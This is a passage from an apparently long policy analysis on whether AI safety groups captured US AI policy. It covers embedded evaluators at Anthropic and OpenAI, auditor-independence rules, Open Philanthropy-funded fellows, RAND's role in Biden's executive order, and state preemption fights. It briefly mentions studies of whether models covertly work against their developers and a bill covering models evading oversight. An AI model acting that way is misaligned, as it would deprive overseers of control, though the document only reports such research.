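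The remaining condition gives embedded evaluators the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Without it, a company could influence the result by choosing what evaluators see. But it can also create a conflict, because people who share an office for months tend to become friends. Amodei's example of banking shows the risk. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff inside the large banks had become too deferential to them. The letter does not ask evaluators to rotate their staff or to make staff wait before taking a job at the company.

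### Whether evaluators would be "unfireable"

Sacks said the evaluators would be "unfireable", but the letter does not guarantee any evaluator a permanent position. It protects evaluators from retaliation for choosing reasonable methods, discovering information or drawing unflattering conclusions. A company could still end the arrangement because of a leak or poor work, or let the contract expire. The promise of continued funding is separate from access, so an evaluator could lose access and keep its funding.

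Sacks has a point about how this might work in practice. A company that removed its evaluators soon after a bad report would have to convince people it had another reason, and many executives would rather tolerate the evaluators. The signatories also want conditions like these "codified, and enforced", which could make removal harder. Gyges has the opposite complaint, that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes and that METR's staff know it. The agreements companies have signed are much closer to what Gyges describes.

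### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The METR team has six people, which is small for a company with thousands of employees.

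OpenAI followed a month later with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
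| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and thought the assessors credible, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House without mentioning the promise, which he took as a retreat. Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

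The details support them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI approves individual staff members at Transluce, which may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though embedded evaluation was supposed to reach those models.

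The assessors did win some useful rights. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and if the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain its own limits essential to the agreement. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested but did not get, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

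OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In September it had set out some of its own terms, including time for companies to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Companies also have legitimate security reasons to limit access. METR itself disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to its account for public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But security is a poor reason to control which employees an assessor may talk to.

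Goodfire fits the letter's conditions least well. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. A firm that helps a company improve its models is in a weak position to judge them for the public, though the work may be valuable to OpenAI.

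The agreement that OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That wording is broad enough to cover an accounting firm, a defence contractor or METR.

### How independence rules work for financial auditors

Gyges says that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. American securities rules forbid auditors to own shares in a client, or to work on an audit if their spouse sits on the client's board. Under the spouse rule, Christiano's spouse could have completed an audit before he joined the OpenAI foundation's board but, if the foundation counts as part of the client, could not have worked on the next one. METR compares well with accountants on payment, since financial auditors take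 payment directly from their clients and METR does not allow this.

Many current rules on auditor independence date from the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other services, so a strict audit could have cost it much more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It required the lead partner to leave the account after five years, and made members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial post with the client. It also moved the choice of auditor from the company's managers to independent directors.

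Before 2002, accountants largely wrote their own auditing standards and reviewed each other's work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave both jobs to a new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. AI evaluators are still at the earlier stage. The AI Evaluator Forum writes standards for its own members' work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a long proposal for auditing AI companies, has authors from METR and Apollo, along with many others, including people from universities and free-market think tanks. No public body checks whether an evaluator follows the rules it helped to write.

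The accountants' rules have not solved the problem either. Companies still pay their auditors, and a firm that gains a reputation for being difficult may lose business. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former employees of the oversight board and obtained secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. But the rules made some conflicts of interest illegal and gave investigators something to enforce, which AI evaluation now lacks.

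### Whether anyone else could do the work

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. This is partly true. Fortune (2026) published an argument that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI sits inside the companies, and that independent verification should become a field of its own, as financial auditing did. Testing is also expensive. One evaluator told Axios that properly testing a model's hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

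Some White House officials and AI executives would prefer evaluators from outside the AI safety community. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, and says a former Trump adviser suggested the programmer John Carmack. Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but direct competitors also have an obvious conflict of interest.

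Large commercial firms have fewer ties to effective altruism but more business with AI companies. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two announced a partnership to sell Anthropic's technology to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. By the letter's test, which excludes evaluators with other significant business, Accenture looks less independent of Anthropic than METR does.

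Technology could give access to some evaluators whom the companies do not know or trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of a system that lets a company and an evaluator run a test together while each keeps its code secret. The pilot fell short of the full design. Even a perfect version would help only with testing models, and an evaluator would still have to talk to employees to learn whether a company follows its own safety rules.

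The shortage of experts explains these ties but does not make them harmless. Gyges proposes having an accounting firm publicly review METR for conflicts of interest and giving a real auditor legal powers that the company cannot revoke. Reviewing conflicts and choosing evaluators require little knowledge of AI, so people from outside the field could do both. METR could also cut some of its ties without hiring anyone, by moving out of the office it shares with AI company staff, paying for the tokens it uses in its own engineering, and keeping anyone married to a company's director away from work on that company.

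## Access to government and whether policy followed

The best evidence that AI safety advocates influenced government comes from Washington in 2023. ChatGPT was new, lawmakers wanted people who could explain it, and Open Philanthropy was funding many of the people who offered to. That year, reporters traced Open Philanthropy's money to aides in Congress and to a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

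### Horizon's fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that prepares people with technical backgrounds for government work. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, called the influence covert. That is too strong, because Horizon listed its fellows on its website, though someone who met one in a senator's office would have had no particular reason to look there.

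Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained the programme the next month in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows trained part-time for about ten weeks, then talked to possible host offices until both sides agreed on a match. They worked full time for the host for one or two years, and Horizon paid most of them a base salary of $105,000. Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Zwetsloot had earlier helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also got most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

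In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Some worked on limiting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many effective altruists support. One fellow supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

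Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Whatever the fellow's role, the outcome disappointed supporters of export controls, because the Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill but Congress left it out of the final version.

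Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Most of the money came from a foundation rather than the industry, though the foundation's backer, Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Stretton's concern about conflicts of interest still applies, because a donor with firm views about AI was paying people who might draft the rules for it.

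Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and turns away donors who want particular policy results. The fellows' work partly supports this. One looked at how to audit AI tools for equity, another helped run the government's free Covid test programme, and several have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to take a pay cut to work on it in Congress, and Horizon's rules don't change that.

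It is reasonable to object to this method, but donors with aims other than effective altruism's have also used it. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with heavy investments in AI, indirectly paid the salary of a White House science official who became the office's chief of staff.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

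The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that critics of METR also mention, had a more direct part in policy. Its head, Jason Matheny, founded CSET and worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes a 2017 speech to effective altruists in which he said government posts offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could "wield incredible influence".

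While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help shape AI policy, according to records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He later became the White House's special adviser on AI and one of the main officials behind the 2023 order, so when RAND, by then led by Matheny, sent advice, Buchanan was among those who received it.

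RAND received the money for its work on emerging technology in the same year as the order. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers could use. Open Philanthropy added $10.5 million in October. Luke Muehlhauser, the grantmaker who posts online as lukeprog, recommended both grants.

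On September 19, 2023, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), recommended six federal actions on AI and biological security. Matheny later told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30.

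Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He said the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations, a claim that can be checked against the order's text.

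| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Operators of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Required reports of location and capacity; told the Commerce Department to propose checks on foreign customers only |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to report their security measures |
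| Independent assessments during training and before release, with power to hold back unsafe models | Required developers to report the results of their own safety tests; gave no power to stop a release |
| A legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Created no general safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic genes check their customers | Called for standards, which buyers with federal research money would have to follow |
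| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Called for standards, enforced in the same way |

Cruz was right about the subjects, apart from the safe harbour, but the order was much weaker than what the testimony proposed. Alstott had compared the independent assessments he wanted to the government's review of rocket launches, and the order included no such review. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, so it mostly required companies to submit reports.

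The most significant match is the threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Alstott described as several times more than anyone had yet used. An exact number is less likely than a concern about bioweapons to appear in two documents independently, so the match suggests that one drew on the other or that both had a common source. A common source is plausible because *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Anderljung and colleagues from AI companies, universities and AI safety groups, had offered the same figure as an example.

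In its replies, RAND acknowledged a limited role in Biden's executive order. A spokesman said in December 2023 that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him saying that RAND exists to do research and share it. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny, its chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked. Both statements could be accurate, since RAND could have drafted provisions without Matheny's involvement.

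RAND therefore helped write one important part of the order, but the White House might have made the same choices without RAND, because Buchanan and others had their own reasons to want such rules. Most of the order did not come from AI safety advocates. Seven other sections set policy on subjects including workers, privacy and civil rights, and in the text the White House condemns AI that deepens discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. AI ethics researchers had been pressing the administration on these concerns for longer than AI safety advocates had been pressing theirs.

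Matheny's most serious conflict of interest was his tie to Anthropic. In October 2023, while RAND was helping to write rules for companies like Anthropic, he was one of five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the power to choose some of the company's directors. In his September 2024 letter, Cruz treated Matheny as a current trustee, although Anthropic says Matheny stepped down in December 2023. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong because most of its money came from Facebook shares.

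### Congress questions the research

Resistance in Congress came quickly. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about the AI Safety Institute it was setting up under the order. In the letter, announced in the committee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), they asked how the agency would choose whom to fund and warned that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had faced too little outside criticism. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the warning to groups such as RAND.

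The co-authorship patterns in *Mind the Gap!* suggest that the complaint about the research was fair. But the letter also shows senior members of Congress were willing to question the field six weeks after its largest success.

In April 2024 the institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Critics saw this as the clearest case of control by staffing, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented it that way. Christiano had put the chance of doom at 50% once AI systems reach human level, and he now ran the government's safety tests. He had no power to keep a model off the market, because companies took part in the tests voluntarily.

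Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the letter, later defended the institute. After the 2024 election he told MeriTalk that it would be "very critical" to the success of AI in the United States, and he urged the incoming Trump administration to keep it. He had criticised the research but still wanted the government to be able to test AI, a position he could have reached without anyone's influence.

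### What governments decided

Access matters to the charge of capture mainly if it led to policy decisions. The table lists major decisions from 2023 to December 2026 and the usual position of safety groups and companies on each, though neither side was ever unanimous.

| Date | Decision | Safety groups wanted | Large companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Mandatory tests and power over dangerous models | Mostly light rules; OpenAI had proposed licensing | Reports to government, no licensing |
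| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, liability for catastrophes | Mostly a veto; Anthropic warmed to it after amendments | Vetoed |
| January 2025 | Future of Biden's order | Keep it | No common position | Trump revoked it |
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | Keep its work on severe risks | Continued cooperation on testing | Renamed AI Security Institute; testing continued |
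| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Keep and fund it | Many also wanted to keep it | Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Reject it | Many wanted it; Anthropic opposed it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Mostly federal rules instead; Anthropic endorsed it | Signed without audits |
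| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | No such order | One national approach | Signed; state laws stayed in force |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | The version the legislature passed | A veto, or a match with California | Signed with weaker terms |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Leading groups opposed replacing state laws | One national standard | No law so far |
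| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits | Generally, one national standard | Signed; yearly audits from 2028 |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Binding rules, and for some a slowdown | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary, including outside auditors or evaluators |

California's SB 1047 was the clearest contest between the two sides. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers over catastrophic harm. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill and the legislature passed it, so the groups had real influence there. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give a false sense of security.

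The renamed institutes are harder to interpret. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the American change as a break with the past, and The Daily Signal quotes him saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". But he also promised to keep AI systems secure. Less than two weeks earlier, the House China Committee (2025) had published a letter from its Republican chairman and senior Democrat asking Lutnick to give the institute a larger role against China. AI ethics lost more than AI safety from the British change, because the government said its renamed institute would not work on bias or free speech and would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

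### The fight over state laws

Since 2025 the main dispute over AI policy in Washington has been about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Most AI companies say following fifty different sets of rules is impractical. Most safety groups want to keep state laws until Congress passes a law at least as strong.

The House approved the ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI while putting almost nothing in their place. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child safety groups joined AI safety groups in opposing it, and the Senate removed it almost unanimously. In November, House Republicans looked for another bill to add the idea to, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That effort also failed,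 and in December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has responded to each federal move since the order by arguing that a president can sue states but cannot repeal their laws by decree, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also published Winters's criticism of Schmidt. It was attacking the industry's influence on AI policy before ChatGPT existed, so effective altruism isn't needed to explain its part in this dispute.

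Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise on June 4, 2026. For three years, their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use of AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have had to cover the theft of models and the risk that a model used inside the company would evade oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

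California's SB 53 already used the same revenue figure and a very similar definition of catastrophe. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft was a substantial offer to groups that had spent three years asking for such rules.

They rejected the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Earlier that week, his group had begun an advertising campaign aimed at Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected,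 according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Anton Leicht, a policy writer who wants strong rules for advanced AI, thought the safety groups had made a mistake. In *The Flood*, he said the safety gains in the draft were real and complained that the advertisements ignored them. One advertisement closed with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the groups gambled by waiting for a better offer and by committing themselves to the broad alliance that had beaten the moratorium. Most members of that alliance, including child safety groups, unions and populists, would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic AI risk.

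Leicht admits he liked the draft, and he thinks it would probably have failed anyway, so he cannot be sure that the safety groups killed it. But his account doesn't fit well with the charge of capture. Groups that controlled AI policy would have had little reason to refuse much of what they wanted in order to keep allies with other priorities. He compares the safety groups to "three labor unions in a trenchcoat", which suggests that their allies had more influence over them than they had over their allies.

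Congress had passed no broad AI law by early December 2026. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but facing a slow process. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that only a fairly weak measure on the electricity costs of AI had a plausible chance before the elections. Democrats then won both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

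### The trouble with counting wins

A tally of the table's twelve entries depends heavily on who scores them. Biden's order, the Senate vote and the Illinois law look like wins for safety groups. The veto of SB 1047, the revocation of Biden's order and Trump's order against state laws look like losses. The other six could be scored as either, so a critic trying to show capture could count them all as wins and report nine successes, while a safety advocate trying to raise donations could count none of them and report three.

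The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to drop that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The result was a gain for safety groups compared with having no law, but a large concession to the companies compared with the bill the legislature had passed.

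The groups also disagree about what they want. A group that wants to halt frontier AI would count the White House Accord as a failure, while one that mainly wants outside testing might call it progress. Leicht and Carson share many worries about AI but judged the outcome of the June draft in opposite ways. Anyone can make the movement look successful by choosing, after each decision, the group whose wishes came closest to the result.

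A law that matches a group's demands may still have another cause. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a panel of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. The panel recommended much of what SB 53 contains, including more openness from developers and protection for whistleblowers. Safety groups also lobbied for SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. As with Stigler's truck limits, the text of the law doesn't show how much the panel, the safety groups and Anthropic each influenced it.

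The cases where safety groups lacked strong allies are more informative. The groups could not stop a hostile president from revoking Biden's order, and they could not persuade a governor under pressure from the largest companies to sign SB 1047. They won their biggest victory, the defeat of the moratorium, with most of the states on their side. The Illinois law is the best place for critics to look for stronger evidence. California had dropped outside audits from SB 53 only a year before, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois was the first state to require them every year. Drafts, emails and lobbying records from Springfield could show who persuaded the legislators.

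### Influence over the agenda and over decisions

Safety groups strongly influenced the policy agenda in 2023. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* gives Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, as the best example. In his account, repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led Sunak to found the first AI safety institute and hold an international summit at Bletchley Park. Leicht argues that politicians knew they did not understand AI, so the few people who could explain it were able to attach their own policy ideas. This fits the R Street Institute's point about new policy areas.

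Politicians still added ideas of their own. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris used the language of existential threats but included disinformation among the dangers to democracy. Cruz's letter treats this as proof that AI safety was a cover for censorship, but it is better evidence that Harris had applied the movement's vocabulary to a subject most of the movement cared little about.

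The safety groups' control over decisions was much weaker than their access, even in the best year. They got reporting rules in the United States and a new testing body in each country, but none of these could stop a company from releasing a model. The American rules also depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel on his own. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Trump did so on the first day of his second term.

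By 2025 the movement had lost much of its influence in Washington, despite its network of fellows and former colleagues. Leicht wrote early that year that politicians now thought they understood AI and associated safety with Biden. In polls, voters supported safety rules but ranked other issues far higher, and neither party had adopted the issue. People with opposing views also held the important posts. David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and co-wrote its AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that thinks he stood to profit from deregulation.

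Leicht was probably too pessimistic when he advised the movement to stay out of fights over state laws, which he thought would use up goodwill for little effect. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws within about a year, and the federal draft he liked in 2026 borrowed from them. California's SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations after Trump revoked the order that first made it federal policy. Influence on state legislatures lasted longer than influence on one White House, and it gave Congress existing text to work from.

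The federal government changed direction in 2026 under officials who disliked the movement. Goldman reported in May that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had rejected (*Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". On June 2 Trump signed an order for voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, focused on cybersecurity. The same month Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of two of its models. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the controls effectively created a licensing regime.

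Critics have to explain why the movement got closer to licensing under Trump than under Biden, and why the first company affected was the one with the strongest ties to effective altruism. Safety advocates cannot easily claim credit, since the same administration included officials as hostile to the movement as Emil Michael. Most plausibly, advocates had helped make government testing of AI models a familiar option, and officials chose it when they decided the models had become a security problem.

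That is lasting influence over the agenda, but officials still made the decisions. The government imposed the controls on Anthropic by executive action, without the independent assessments that Alstott had proposed in 2023. The September Accord was voluntary, and Trump had already rejected the international slowdown that many in the movement wanted most.

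## The opposite charge, that AI companies use safety for their own ends

Many critics think that AI companies, Anthropic above all, use public fear of AI to get the rules they want, and that safety groups help them, knowingly or not. Both opponents and supporters of regulation make this charge, though they disagree about which rules the companies want.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked on regulation in Washington, described this kind of alliance in 1983. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, especially on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The two groups could both help the ban pass without meeting or conspiring. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason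 to vote for it, and the bootleggers could quietly reward those who did.

People who profit from a rule tend to care about its details more than moral campaigners do. Coal is a standard example. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while mining interests in the East wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. A plain limit on emissions would have let power companies comply by switching to western coal. One can therefore identify the bootleggers, those who profit from the rule, by comparing it with another that would serve the moral purpose equally well and seeing who gains from the difference.

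Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his 2023 essay. He described people who fear the technology as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. In his version companies want strict rules, while critics from AI ethics usually expect them to want weak rules or none. These critics think the safety movement helps companies by drawing attention to distant dangers, or to tests that companies can run themselves.

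### Sacks's case against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on October 14, 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his post on X, in which he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, found it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

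Sacks had some basis for his complaint, since Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which became law about two weeks before his post. But "principally responsible" overstates the company's role. Many state AI bills deal with deepfakes, hiring or children's use of chatbots. Many startups disliked Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions, but that law aimed to prevent discrimination, which is a concern of AI ethics more than AI safety.

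Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and govern the pace of the most advanced models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

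Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses were adopting. Other opponents of regulation have made similar arguments. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* predicted that stricter rules would entrench Anthropic at its competitors' expense. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blamed fear of superintelligence for decisions that concentrate the industry.

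### Fixed costs and size thresholds

The mechanism Sacks describes is real in many industries. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every company $5 million a year, whatever its size. A startup with revenue of $10 million would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. The large company might welcome the law if it drove out enough startups.

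The main frontier AI laws use size thresholds that remove most of this effect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer just above that threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on it. Compliance would have to cost $50 million a year to reach 10%. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a lower threshold, but it still applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which most startups can't afford.

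Amodei cited these thresholds in his defence when he debated the investor Gavin Baker on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that it had objected to the lower bar in SB 1047. An analysis in Lawfare found that he repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare young companies that are not working at the frontier. He exaggerated slightly when he told Baker that SB 53 completely exempts smaller companies. A developer below the revenue line that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, though a typical startup could not afford that much computing.

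The small custom models in Sacks's November reply fall well below these thresholds, and Amodei called his outline a plan for "frontier AI legislation". The objection would become stronger if lawmakers later lowered the thresholds, which they might have reason to do. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, a law that covers only the richest developers will miss some of the danger, but extending it to everyone will have the effect Sacks describes.

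The European Union's AI Act comes closer to his description. It imposes basic duties on developers of general-purpose models whatever their revenue, and sets the threshold for its strictest duties by computing power. A small European developer could therefore face costs that a similar company in California would not, though the law makes some allowances for small firms.

Thresholds protect startups, but they do not stop Anthropic from gaining an advantage over companies of its own size. One former congressional staffer, in interviews discussed below, said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law barely raises their costs, while less careful competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, two years before SB 53 required one. The advantage was probably small, because OpenAI and Google also had such documents by then.

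Anthropic has more to gain from limits on substitutes, one of the four benefits in Stigler's theory. The cheapest substitutes for its Claude models are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Amodei's September plan included keeping American export controls on advanced chips, which make it harder for those companies to compete. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The coal test is inconclusive here, because any rule that slows Chinese developers also helps their American competitors.

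A coordinated slowdown could also benefit AI companies commercially. Competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money they would otherwise spend on the race, which is one reason antitrust authorities distrust such agreements. Amodei replies that his preferred version would restrain only the very best models and let everyone else catch up. If it worked that way, the leading companies would lose customers to cheaper rivals. The result would depend on how many companies the limit covered, and Yandle would expect companies that stood to profit to try to influence that kind of detail.

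### Rules that companies write for themselves

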